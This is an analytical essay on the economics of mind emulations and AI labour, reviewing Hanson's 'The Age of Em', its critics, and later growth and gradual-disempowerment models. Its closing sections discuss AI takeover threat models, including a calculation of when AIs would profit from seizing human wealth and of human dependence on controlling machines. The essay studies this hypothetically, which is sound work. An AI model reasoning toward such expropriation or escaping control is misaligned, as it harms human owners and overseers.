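Treaties usually fail when each side suspects the other of cheating. Inspectors help, but a country may refuse to admit them for fear that they will take military secrets home. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams made up of copies from every member of the alliance. The teams could watch every member, and each inspector could independently warn the outside world if another member cheated. Their messages would be short and public, to prevent them from hiding codes. After each inspection, the inspectors would return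 to their saved states and forget what they had seen. Loyal copies could therefore make peace easier to enforce, although they could also make starting a war less frightening.

According to Bostrom, a leader could still order her staff to build forbidden weapons and hide the work from her, then erase her memory of the order so that she would pass a lie detector. He adds that governments might agree that a treaty would benefit them all but fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

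Hanson expects many powers to persist. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that if sharing values became more worthwhile, groups should grow somewhat larger than today's, but not to the size of the world. Copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate a little better because they have the same values, but he sees no particular reason for this to extend much further. Different places and jobs would still reward different kinds of minds, which could cooperate through trade without merging.

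These are good reasons to doubt that one clan would take over every industry by being more efficient. They don't rule out a treaty among clans that remain different but want to avoid war, or conquest, since a group that has disarmed its rivals can stay in power without being efficient.

A singleton wouldn't necessarily invalidate the economic models. Bostrom allows that it could contain a wide variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does. If the singleton enforced contracts, protected property and let people make copies, clans would still compete for work and wages would still fall towards the cost of hardware. Investors might even be safer than they would be among rival powers that could bomb their data centres. But they would depend on one government to keep its promises, and they couldn't move their money to another country.

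## Whether economics built on human behaviour still applies

Whether a world government would keep its promises to investors depends on how its members behave, and the same is true of courts, lenders and armies. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson explains how he predicts emulations' behaviour from what researchers know about people. He assumes one disruptive technology and works out its effects with "today's standard academic consensus science", trying to be creative only about the question. He starts with physics and electrical engineering, then moves to economics and business, and ends with sociology and psychology.

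Hanson's book keeps human psychology nearly fixed. He expects the typical emulation to be as able and driven as an Olympic medallist or a head of state, but he thinks almost all would be near the range of human variation. In a reply to Hanson, Caplan complains that the whole book depends on emulations being "just as human as you or me".

In a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex, Hanson uses data on human fatigue to predict how emulations will work. Mental fatigue lowers a person's performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores about 1% a minute, so people need to rest for roughly a tenth of the working day. Hanson infers that many jobs for emulations will last about an hour, and that many short-lived copies will exist for about that long. This inference is reasonable if the emulation is accurate and unaltered, since it should then tire as its original did.

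Hanson predicts emulations' values in a similar way. People in poor countries value conformity, religion and hard work more than people in rich countries do, and he thinks subsistence farmers had much the same outlook. Because emulations would earn little more than subsistence, he expects them to be more conservative and religious than rich people today. This inference is weaker because an emulation in a virtual mansion faces different threats from a farmer whose crop has failed, and Hanson suggests that people conform when they fear the threats behind social pressure. An emulation might fear losing its computer as farmers feared famine, but no survey covers that case.

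Hanson defends applying economics to emulations by arguing that they are copies of people and that economic reasoning has worked in very different societies. In his review *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em*, the political scientist Paul Musgrave (2016) calls this a big wager that much of social science is as universal as physics. For example, he says, it implies that commodity markets should work the same way in Star Trek's Klingon Empire as they did in Babylon.

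In *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares his forecasts to climate science. Nobody can predict next year's weather day by day, but scientists can predict how a lasting change, such as more carbon in the air, will shift the usual range of weather. The comparison is fair as long as the underlying laws stay the same, as the physics of air does when carbon dioxide is added. But emulation could change the people whose behaviour economists have measured.

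### Taking Mercury apart

Stuart Armstrong, who had written a paper with Anders Sandberg on how a civilisation could spread through the universe, argues in the LessWrong forum post *Cosmic expansion vs uploads economics?* that emulations might transform the economy too quickly for Hanson's assumptions to hold. If emulated workers can run all factories, including those that build more factories, the workers could take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. About six hours of the sun's output would then be enough to launch self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. Armstrong admits that unforeseen obstacles might slow this down.

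One reader doubted that emulations would remove more than a few of the difficulties of building a Dyson sphere. Another asked why much simpler robots wouldn't be enough. Someone, apparently Armstrong, replied that running factories and fixing problems was still hard for AI but not for people, so emulations could do this work and growth would compound.

A third reader pointed out that resources would still be scarce inside a Dyson sphere, and that supply and demand curves would still slope the same way. Armstrong seems to have accepted this. He objected instead to Hanson's assumption that society would stay relatively fixed during the transition, since changes on this scale might come immediately.

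Dyson spheres probably wouldn't come that fast. People now use about 20 trillion watts, and the sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. If energy use grew in step with output, the economy would have to double about 44 times to use all the sun's energy, but Hanson's emulation era has at most about 24 doublings. The earlier estimate that industry could surround the sun with thin solar cells in two years of monthly doubling would put the project at the very end of the era. Slower growth would delay both the Dyson sphere and the end of the era, because Hanson measures the era in doublings.

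Hanson also thinks that emulations would stay on Earth because travel to other planets is too slow for them. A six-month flight lasts 500 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed. The crew could pause themselves for the journey, but their investors would still have to wait. If the economy doubles every month, money invested on Earth grows 64-fold in six months, and a project on Mercury would have to beat that return. It would become attractive only once growth on Earth had slowed.

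Reaching other galaxies would be even less urgent. Sandberg writes in his blog post *Festina Lente* (2013) that, according to the joint paper, it is worth waiting a million years for ships that travel a few per cent of lightspeed faster.

Armstrong's point about social continuity is harder to answer. Hanson expects humans to be rich because they own everything the emulation economy grows from, but nobody owns Mercury. Human shareholders would profit from it only if they owned the companies that got there and courts upheld those companies' claims. Humans would also need the builders to let sunlight through to Earth. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's output, so the builders would give up very little energy by sparing it, but somebody would have to make every builder comply.

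The wage argument would still hold despite all of this. If solar power and automated upkeep removed the lawyer's $5,000 of yearly running costs, her break-even wage would fall from $15,000 to $10,000, with $5,000 covering interest on her hardware and $5,000 covering her own consumption.

### Minds edited for work

Hanson accepts that engineers would learn to make small adjustments to emulated minds. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, starts his objection on Slate Star Codex from this point, and thinks they would learn quickly. Researchers today can't easily open a living brain, and the law restricts what they may do to it. With emulations, they could run trials on thousands of identical copies and restore any that were harmed. An adjustment could work like a drug that acts on only one part of the brain, and an emulation has no body to suffer side effects.

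Hanson suggests that many of the most productive emulations might agree to suppress their sexual desires. Alexander says a high dose of an existing antidepressant can already do that, and expects the change almost as soon as the emulation era begins. He is more worried about permanent doses of something like a stimulant, which would leave workers unable to let their minds wander. He also worries that a boss who controlled the brain's reward centre could make any task feel worth doing, a condition he considers more abject than slavery.

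Competition would spread these changes, since employers could copy the few people who agreed to them.

Alexander uses the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars to show where this might lead. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a customer wants to drive her child to football practice. The company replaces the inventor, workers and executive with software because software is cheaper. Later, its shareholders are banks run by software, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Output keeps growing, but nobody wants it for anything except producing more output. Alexander takes the idea of this "Ascended Economy" from the philosopher Nick Land, and he sees little difference between it and a world of fully edited emulations.

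In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. Workers whose minds wander may notice a hidden problem or opportunity. Those who attend only to the task in front of them often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex can help with that. These habits evolved because they helped people compete, so Hanson expects employers to repair and reuse them rather than remove them. His example is Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist and prolific writer whom an emulation economy would want to copy much as he is.

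That is a good answer for managers, inventors and lawyers with long careers, but Hanson expects most emulations at any one time to be short-lived copies. A copy that exists for an hour to check one contract has no use for office friendships, and any opportunity it notices is lost unless the copy reports it. A clan could therefore keep its long-lived members nearly human and edit the copies they send out to work.

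Such edits would be very profitable. A commenter on Hanson's post imagines a version of a worker that needs 10% less processing power and pays 5% of its wages to the researchers who made it. In the lawyer example, the edit would save $1,000 of the $10,000 a year that a copy spends on hardware interest and running costs. The licence would cost $750 a year, leaving the copy $250 better off. With 20 million lawyers, the researchers would collect $15 billion a year.

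The economics of wages would again still apply. An edit that removed the desire for any comforts would lower the break-even wage by another $5,000. The editing does more to weaken Hanson's case that humans would keep their property, which relies on working emulations that hope to retire and want the law to protect slow minds. A worker edited to want nothing but work would have no such hope, so the wishes of its employer, and of anyone else who controlled its rewards, would matter instead.

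For an economy to have no human purposes, humans would also have to stop being important customers. As long as they own shares and spend the dividends, some production serves them. But their share of world income could fall to about 1% in ten years even if no one took their property, and nearly all other production could by then serve no human purpose.

### Cities, governments and wars

Other reviewers accept that emulations would be fairly human but doubt that findings from today's societies fit such a different setting. Baum calls some of Hanson's extrapolations "strained" in extracts that Hanson answers on Overcoming Bias. Hanson predicts that emulations will gain from crowding into cities, and cites a popular article about Amazon's large data centres. Baum says emulation cities might well be large for similar reasons, but that the size of today's data centres doesn't imply it.

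Hanson, who has taught urban economics, replies that economists understand in some detail what draws activity together and what spreads it out. He argues that traffic congestion, one of the main forces limiting cities today, would matter much less to emulations, who could meet without moving, while most of the forces that favour crowding would remain. Caplan disagrees in *Hanson's Predictions*, published on Bet On It. He says that working from home hasn't produced much larger cities so far, and that virtual people would lose most of the social reasons to live near one another.

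A commenter on Overcoming Bias gives a better argument for cities, which is that messages take time to travel. Through optical fibre, a message from New York to Los Angeles, roughly 4,000 kilometres away, takes at least 40 milliseconds to get a reply. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as a 40-second wait. Across a city ten kilometres wide, the wait would feel like a tenth of a second. So if their work required conversation, emulations would have a strong reason to live close together even if they had none of our social habits. Baum is right that data centres are poor evidence for this, but the prediction still seems fairly safe.

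Predictions about institutions are less reliable. The political scientist Henry Farrell writes in the Washington Monthly that Hanson expects evolution to converge rapidly on efficient arrangements. Farrell argues that organisations in real markets grow alike at least as much through politics and people's preference for their own kind as through efficiency. He also can't tell whether Hanson's emulations are free agents or slaves. He points to the novels of Hannu Rajaniemi, in which the techniques that create copied minds can also reshape and break them, and vast hierarchies of exploitation replace markets.

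When evidence doesn't settle which institutions emulations would choose, a forecaster can fall back on their own preferences. Baum suspects this happened in the book's pages on prediction markets, which let people bet on future events and which Hanson has long promoted. Nikola Danaylov, who interviews futurists for a podcast, accused Hanson of passing off libertarian politics as social science, for instance by giving fast emulations 1,000 times as many votes.

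In *Is Social Science Extremist?*, Hanson takes Danaylov to mean that nobody can predict choices that involve ethics and free will. He doubts that Danaylov objected when some 90 other guests made such forecasts, and suspects that Danaylov simply disliked Hanson's. The fact that free choices can be predictable doesn't mean that this particular choice is. Hanson's summary says only that voting weighted by speed "may work", which is closer to a proposal than a forecast.

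Musgrave doesn't object to applying social science to emulations. His biggest concern is that Hanson doesn't seriously consider how failed bargaining and coordination can lead to war and predation. He notes that the book's longest description of wars is only two and a half pages. If emulations care about status, clan loyalty and intellectual property, they will quarrel over things that are hard to divide, such as being the most respected clan in a city. Musgrave thinks such disputes make war more likely. War would in turn favour central authorities that can organise violence, so Hanson would need a theory of the state, which his account of largely stateless markets lacks.

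Hanson finds a partial answer in history, noting that deaths from war have fallen fairly steadily since farming began. But he also writes that forager groups didn't wage war, and that farming made war possible by settling people densely in one place. By his account, then, one great economic transition brought organised war and the next came with more peace. That record gives little reason for confidence that a third would be peaceful, especially if it crowds most of the population into a few cities that an enemy could target.

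### How much psychology each prediction needs

In *Social Science Critics*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes the reviewer Jonathan Cowie, who he thinks is suggesting that social science applies only to biological creatures. More usefully, a commenter on the blog would expect economics to describe extraterrestrials but wouldn't expect them to form couples or enjoy leisure, and thought edited emulations might differ from us in the same way. Another commenter agreed that much of economics still works for people who take amphetamines or have been castrated.

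Hanson's predictions can be sorted along these lines.

| Prediction | What emulations must be like | Reliance on human behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall to near the cost of hardware | Able to do the work, with some willing to do it at that wage | Little |
| Growth speeds up | Able to do nearly all work, including making computers | Little |
| Emulations crowd into cities | In frequent need of quick replies | Some |
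| Emulations rest for a tenth of the day | As easily tired as people | Much |
| Borrowers repay and owners keep their property | Convinced that the same law protects them | Much |
| Humans live as retired investors | Hoping to retire, and attached to some humans | Much |
| Clans compete in peace | Readier to bargain than to fight | Much |

The wage prediction depends on what a copy costs and on whether lenders can finance more copies. It doesn't require lenders to be rational. Suppose they choose borrowers at random, and a copied lawyer costs $15,000 a year. At a wage of $20,000, lenders who happened to back lawyers make money and have more to lend the next year. At $12,000, they lose money and have less to lend. The wage therefore still moves towards $15,000. Caplan wrote on Econlib that the Malthusian model, which has failed for biological humans for centuries, "finally comes into its own"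 when minds can be copied.

Caplan's test of five random pages gives some further support to this division. He rejects Hanson's psychology and most of the claims on those pages about clans, identity and disagreement. But he agrees that firms with productive teams could copy them and quickly displace their rivals, and that people with no assets or helpers would starve once they couldn't earn wages. He also accepts that growth would be faster, but only by a few percentage points.

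The blog Cold Takes calls *The Age of Em* "overly specific" in many places. It attributes the strangeness of a future with emulated minds to the ability to duplicate minds and to control their experiences and surroundings. Duplication is enough to produce low wages, but control makes Hanson's psychological predictions less reliable, because whoever has that control can change the minds he assumes will stay human.

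Almost all the conditions for social stability rely heavily on behaviour. Enforceable loans, secure property, permission to copy, competition and the absence of ruinous war all depend on what judges, voters, rulers and soldiers choose to do. Preventing the theft of copies is a partial exception, since good encryption works against any thief. The wage and growth predictions also depend on lenders expecting repayment, so economists must guess how people will behave before they can predict the wage from costs.

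During the transition, many of those judges and voters would still be biological humans, whose behaviour social scientists have studied directly, but the evidence is mixed. Hanson writes in *The Age of Em* that in earlier transitions, the people who owned the old era's means of production quickly lost their dominance to those who adopted the new ones. He also thinks each transition shared its gains more widely than the last. All but one subspecies died out when humans first emerged, many foragers became farmers, and much of the world eventually gained from industry. He expects emulation to break this trend and spread its gains less equally than recent transitions did, although most humans would still benefit materially.

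Editing could also make emulations more peaceful and honest, which would help human owners. Musgrave points out that a single predatory emulation able to copy itself could then cause havoc among them. He thinks the others might adapt by dividing into types, some more inclined to coerce or deceive and some to cooperate. An economist would need to know how common each type was to judge how safe property was, and couldn't learn this from research on people.

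## What later models of AI labour say about institutions

Research on people is an even weaker guide to artificial intelligence than to emulations, because AI systems are not copied from human brains. Economists still study AI using Hanson's main modelling assumption, that firms can produce workers as they produce machines. Under that assumption, the growth equations look the same whether the workers are emulations or AI systems. AI has also advanced much further than emulation. Companies already sell AI systems that write software and answer customers' questions, while the most complete brain models are still of worms and flies.

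Anton Korinek, who surveyed growth models of AI with Philip Trammell, moved from studying financial crises to studying AI in 2015. Cole reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026) that Korinek now leads research at Anthropic and warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

### What carries over from emulation

An AI lawyer needs no virtual comforts, so the break-even wage in the contract lawyer example would fall from $15,000 to $10,000. A firm can copy, store and pause an AI much as it could an emulation. The predictions of low wages and fast growth therefore also apply to AI, as does the prediction that very fast workers would cause trouble for slow courts.

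Lenders would find it easier to finance AI workers than emulations, because they would have to collect an emulation's loan from a worker with human motives, who may claim a right not to be switched off. Today, a lender finances an AI worker by lending to the company that owns the servers, and can repossess them like other equipment. Ordinary commercial law covers the loan as long as AI systems are property.

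Hanson's reasons for expecting emulations to behave well don't apply to AI, so anyone who expects AI workers to respect human property needs another argument. An AI has no living parents or human spouse, and it doesn't look forward to a slow retirement. Its character also didn't come from a volunteer whom employers could interview first.

### Hanson's views in 2026

Hanson was still lecturing on emulation in 2026, when he gave a talk named after *The Age of Em* at a Foresight Institute event. But in *AI is Acceleration*, a blog post from the same year, he treats AIs and emulations alike. He argues that most worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI may only bring sooner. He also applies his Malthusian argument about emulations' wages to AIs, since firms could multiply them just as quickly. When AIs can replace nearly all human labour, human wages should fall to the cost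 of running an AI, which is well below what a person needs to live on.

Hanson therefore advises people to insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs. In an older post, *Robots took most jobs insurance*, he explains how. A fund buys shares, bonds and property around the world and splits each unit into two claims. Workers buy the first, which pays out if machines suddenly take most jobs by a given date. Investors buy the second, which pays out if that doesn't happen. Hanson would define the event as labour force participation falling from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. Because the same assets back both claims, no insurer can go bankrupt. The price of the workers' claim would also show how likely investors think the event is.

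Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, but that covers only one year's pay. To draw $30,000 every year from investments that return 5%, a worker would need a payout of $600,000, which would cost $6,000 a year to insure at the same odds. At the 47% return in Hanson's growth model, a payout of about $64,000 would be enough, and the cover would cost about $640 a year. The insurance is therefore cheap only if the machines that take the jobs also produce an investment boom. The policy would pay nothing if the same job losses took 12 years.

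The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment changed society for the worse. Hanson answered that society would worsen less if more people had insurance. Insurance could plausibly reduce riots and populist election wins, but workers' claims must still be honoured if these happen. Splitting an index fund protects workers if an insurer goes bankrupt, but not if a government cancels the contracts.

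Hanson is less reassuring about conflict in *AI is Acceleration*. He writes that descendants have always grown more capable than their living ancestors, changed their values against the ancestors' wishes, and eventually won most conflicts with them. He counts AIs as our descendants and expects the same of them. To prevent this, he thinks, ancestors would need "unprecedented powers over descendants". His older hope that humans will live as retirees could still hold, since old people today lose most arguments about morals and politics and still collect their pensions. But it would depend more on property law, which would have to protect people who had lost every other kind of conflict.

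Hanson has also come to doubt that today's institutions will last even without AI. The Trajectory, an interview series, summarises his view as a warning that humanity is losing its capacity to adapt and that the current world order will probably collapse. His posts from autumn 2026 are mostly about this "cultural drift", and one suggests that civilisations may fall and rise indefinitely. A decline over many generations would hardly affect an economic transition that takes five years. If the decline is faster or AI arrives later, institutional continuity could fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

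### Labour's share and the level of wages

Labour can lose most of its share of income while wages rise. Trammell and Korinek show how in a standard production function with two inputs:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

K is capital and L is labour, and A and B measure how much technology raises the productivity of each. ρ measures how easily capital can replace labour. At ρ = 1, capital is a perfect substitute for labour. If ρ is below zero, production requires both, as haulage requires both lorries and drivers. Suppose that effective labour, BL, stays at 1 while effective capital, AK, grows from 1 to 100.

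| ρ | Output multiplies by | Wage multiplies by | Labour's share goes from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 3.9 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 5.5 | 9% |
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 1% |

In the first row, people are the bottleneck, so adding capital raises wages and growth soon stops. In the second, workers earn several times as much, although their share of income has collapsed. In the last row, a machine can do anything a worker can, and wages stagnate. They would fall only if something else were scarce, such as the fixed input in Hanson's model.

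Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that ρ was well below zero in the past. They survey models in which AI raises ρ or lets capital take over more and more separate tasks. They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably speed up growth and lower labour's share of income.

A more recent model, in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, resembles the first row. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist who also writes about emulation, co-wrote the paper, which the economics podcast Justified Posteriors has discussed. The model divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. Output and wages level off even if AI grows without limit, because thinking alone can't move goods or pour concrete. That seems right for software confined to data centres, but it would not hold if cheap robots let the physical sector grow too. Hanson's emulations would run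 the factories that build such robots.

Labour could also keep its share if people tire of machine-made goods. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives an example in which a consumer's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K now stands for goods made by capital and L for goods made by human labour. At first she cares far more about the former. But each additional unit adds less, and the supply of human labour doesn't grow. With L fixed at 1, labour receives 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Almost every additional dollar goes to the waiter or the musician.

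Forethought nonetheless expects labour's share to approach zero eventually. It also points out that a few top entertainers could earn whatever share remains, in which case typical wages would still shrink relative to the economy. The example depends on the consumer running out of machine-made things to want. At K = 5 she has over 99% of the satisfaction that machine-made goods can ever give her. If AI kept inventing new kinds of goods, she might never reach that point.

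### When machines can do most tasks

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. They divide work into tiny tasks and rank these by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs. Machines can do every task below a moving frontier, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any one holds back the whole economy.

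Automation first raises wages, because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later it lowers them, because too many people crowd into too few tasks. Eventually some workers have to return to tasks that machines also do, and from then on every worker earns only what a machine earns. This happens while some tasks still need people. With L workers and K units of capital, each able to do one worker's job on automated tasks, the assumptions put the threshold at

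share of tasks automated = K / (K + L).

With three units of capital per worker, the figure is 75%. The table shows this case, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Earnings of one unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 3.95 | 1.40 | 0.85 |
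| 75% to 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The wage peaks when machines do half of all tasks and then drops by 56%, although output keeps rising until the threshold. More investment can reverse the drop. If capital triples to nine units while automation stays at 75%, the threshold moves up to 90% and the wage rises to 4. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation. Once machines can do every task, more capital no longer reverses the drop, because no tasks are left that only workers can do.

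Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, tasks have no maximum complexity and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining ones each period, so output and wages rise forever at about their historical pace. Two AGI scenarios reach full automation, one within 20 years and the other within five. In both, growth becomes about ten times faster, and wages collapse before automation is complete. In the last scenario, AI quickly automates many jobs but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse and then recover as investment catches up, but workers couldn't tell during the collapse whether it was temporary.

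The change for workers is less sudden in Korinek and Suh's model than in Hanson's, where machine workers stay unprofitable until they can do a person's whole job. But Korinek and Suh also take the rate of automation as given. When they let AI automate innovation too, returns to all inputs rise, including wages, and growth may accelerate without limit. A shortage of an input that nobody can produce, such as a mineral, can instead make growth stagnate and wages collapse.

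### One household that owns everything

In Korinek and Suh's baseline model, one representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. In their example, when automation rises from 50% to 75%, the household loses 1.25 in wages but gains 2.25 in capital income, so its total income rises from 3 to 4. The household therefore has no economic reason to riot, and there is no need for a tax to redistribute income.

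If workers and owners are different people, the worker's income falls from 2.25 to 1 and the owner's rises from 0.75 to 3. A tax of about 42% on the owner's income would restore the worker's old standard of living and leave the owner with 1.75, more than twice what she had before. Almost everyone could gain, as Hanson argued in 1994. But the model leaves out the parliament that would pass the tax, the court that would collect it, and the possibility that someone might use the owner's new wealth to stop either.

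Korinek and Suh do consider some choices a society could make. They find slowing automation can help workers considerably but gives up a growing fraction of output. In their example, stopping automation at 50% gives workers the highest possible wage but forgoes a quarter of output. A society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages can keep growing even after machines could do everything. Reserving the jobs of judges and lawmakers would also keep people in charge of the institutions that protect everyone else's property. Reserving them would require a government strong enough to resist competition from countries that don't.

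Trammell and Korinek leave distribution out of their survey to keep it focused. They mostly assume that everyone who wants a job has one, which they consider harmless over the medium or longer term in a world like that of the past century. But they add that mass unemployment may need attention if the world changes drastically and wages fall a lot. These choices are reasonable in a survey about growth, but they mean that its results, like those of Hanson's 2001 model, can't show whether the original owners are still the owners at the end.

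### States that don't need their citizens

In a lecture on *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek says that land was the scarce input for most of history, and rulers could treat people as disposable. The industrial revolution made people the scarce input. If machines can reproduce labour, the scarce input will once again be something other than people.

A fall in wages would matter to governments as well as employers. Suppose that educating a child costs the state $150,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by $1 million. At a tax rate of 30%, the state collects $300,000 in extra tax, so even a ruler who doesn't care about the child has a reason to pay for her schooling. If AI pushes wages down until education adds only $50,000 to her earnings, the state collects only $15,000. It would then lose money on her schooling, and would pay for it only if somebody in power cared about her or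 feared her parents.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, examines this kind of failure as a tail risk, not a forecast. He argues that owners of capital have always needed workers and rulers have needed soldiers. When industrialisation destroyed older ways of life and created a threat of revolution, the advanced economies built welfare states to prevent one. With capable AI and humanoid robots, a country's output and military strength would no longer depend on its population. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income.

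Carvalho also expects power to concentrate before that. In his scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies special, favourable laws. The companies use this advantage to buy up energy, logistics and other industries, and then merge into the security state. The AI sector could refuse a country access to its systems, with an effect equivalent to a national strike. This part of his argument assumes that competitors can't catch up cheaply. His argument about the loss of mutual dependence doesn't need that assumption, because any number of competing companies could replace workers.

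Carvalho adds a mechanism that the growth models leave out, because they compare AI with a human worker of fixed ability. He thinks people who have to compete with AI may stop investing in skills and may have fewer successful people to learn from. Human productivity would then fall while machines improved, and people could lose even the jobs in which they once had an advantage.

In Carvalho's scenario, growth never takes off, and GDP could shrink dramatically. But Trammell and Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast why they think a collapse in demand is unlikely. In the growth models, whoever receives the income spends or invests it. Output could still shrink if a small elite wanted only a fixed list of services and had no interest in further wealth, but that seems unlikely of people who had just taken over the world economy. Carvalho's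 claims about power don't depend on GDP falling, because most citizens could be abandoned even in an economy growing at 45% a year.

Carvalho's argument requires an elite that sees its interest and acts on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and others, argues that people could lose power without anyone planning it. In a later post that summarises the argument, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit writes that economies, states and cultures serve people mostly because people are extremely useful to them. He expects these systems to drift away from human interests when human thinking stops being useful. Each step can be sensible and lawful, as when a firm replaces its human managers because its competitors have done so, or a ministry replaces its officials because software is cheaper.

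The computer scientist David Duvenaud takes a similar view. In an interview that Wiblin summarises, he calls liberal democracy an "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. He estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. States did need educated workers and willing soldiers when most of them became democratic, but this doesn't show that they would stop being democratic once the need ended.

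Culture could also harm human owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic but critical set of notes, especially praises the argument that cultures which made their members unproductive have tended to die out with them, and that machines doing the work remove this limit. In Hanson's growth model, human investors must reinvest nearly all their returns to keep their share of the economy. If machine-written advertising persuaded them to spend the money instead, they could lose most of that share without any theft.

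### Votes, shares and transfers

Citizens who produce nothing would still have votes, but if nobody's labour mattered, a government that ignored an election would have less to fear. Although democracies already spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work, most voters have retired relatives and expect to retire themselves, and pensioners' children can strike or refuse to serve in the army.

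*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) treats this problem as serious but does not predict disaster. It describes one future in which new kinds of work replace the old, and the main task is to manage the change. In another, human expertise loses its economic value, and the central challenge is to keep democracy stable when the labour market no longer gives most adults an income.

The usual answers are taxes on AI companies and broad ownership of shares. On *Justified Posteriors*, the economist behind the saturation model suggested an insurance scheme for displaced workers and a "Digital Dividend", which would pay everyone cash from a small tax on the digital sector and could grow if the jobs didn't come back. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that labour-replacing AI also gives those in power less reason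 to care about people. That is a reason to pass such a law early, while workers can still bargain for it. Carvalho suggests competition policy and changes to political institutions, which also need a government that still answers to its voters.

Guive Assadi's defence of property rights does not depend on humans being useful. Salib and Goldstein, who also want AIs to own property, picture AIs that still hire people, for example to maintain data centres. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that humans could live entirely on income from their property, and that AIs with property of their own would leave them alone because expropriation might damage capital markets in general.

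In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that secure property is a focal point, a rule that people follow because they expect others to. It doesn't depend on affection or on who has more hard power. He notes that hunter-gatherers ridiculed, shunned and sometimes murdered skilled hunters who didn't share enough, and that none of them tolerated inequality as all large modern societies do. If people learned to respect strangers' wealth, then human instincts aren't what protects it, and AIs might learn the same rule.

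### When seizing human wealth would pay

None of the growth models described here lets the security of property depend on who holds economic power. Assadi's argument does connect the two, and a very simple calculation shows where it is strong. Let humans own a share s of all wealth and AIs own the rest, 1 − s. If the AIs seize everything, they own all of it, but each now has less secure property. Suppose they expect to lose a fraction d of their wealth as a result. They keep 1 − d, so the seizure pays only if

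1 − d > 1 − s, or d < s.

If humans own 1% of the world, an expected loss of a little over 1% is enough to deter AIs from seizing it. At the beginning, humans own nearly everything, so AIs would gain from a seizure even if they lost the equivalent of most of what they took. Giving property to AIs that own nothing would give them something to lose, but a small amount would do little to deter them while the human share is large. In those years, human owners would have to rely on controlling the machines, which depends on hard power after all.

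In Hanson's growth model, the human share could fall to about 1% within ten years even if human income per head held steady. By then, Assadi's argument would be much stronger, provided that d hadn't fallen too. It might fall if AI courts and AI lenders began to treat humans as a separate class, so that robbing them set no precedent for anyone else. Kulveit's argument gives reason to expect this kind of drift. The calculation also treats the AIs as a single group, whereas Assadi's focal point would protect humans partly because no AI could be sure that the others would join in robbing them.

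The same inequality applies to a human elite with robot soldiers. If the elite owns 90% of all wealth and the public owns 10%, the elite gains from confiscating the public's shares only if it expects to lose less than 10% from the damage to property law. Members of the elite who fear one another may well leave those shares alone. But the elite could cut a basic income without taking anyone's shares or unsettling capital markets. Under Assadi's argument, people who own part of the machine economy are therefore safer than people who live on payments from it, which is a reason to give citizens shares while they can still insist on getting them.
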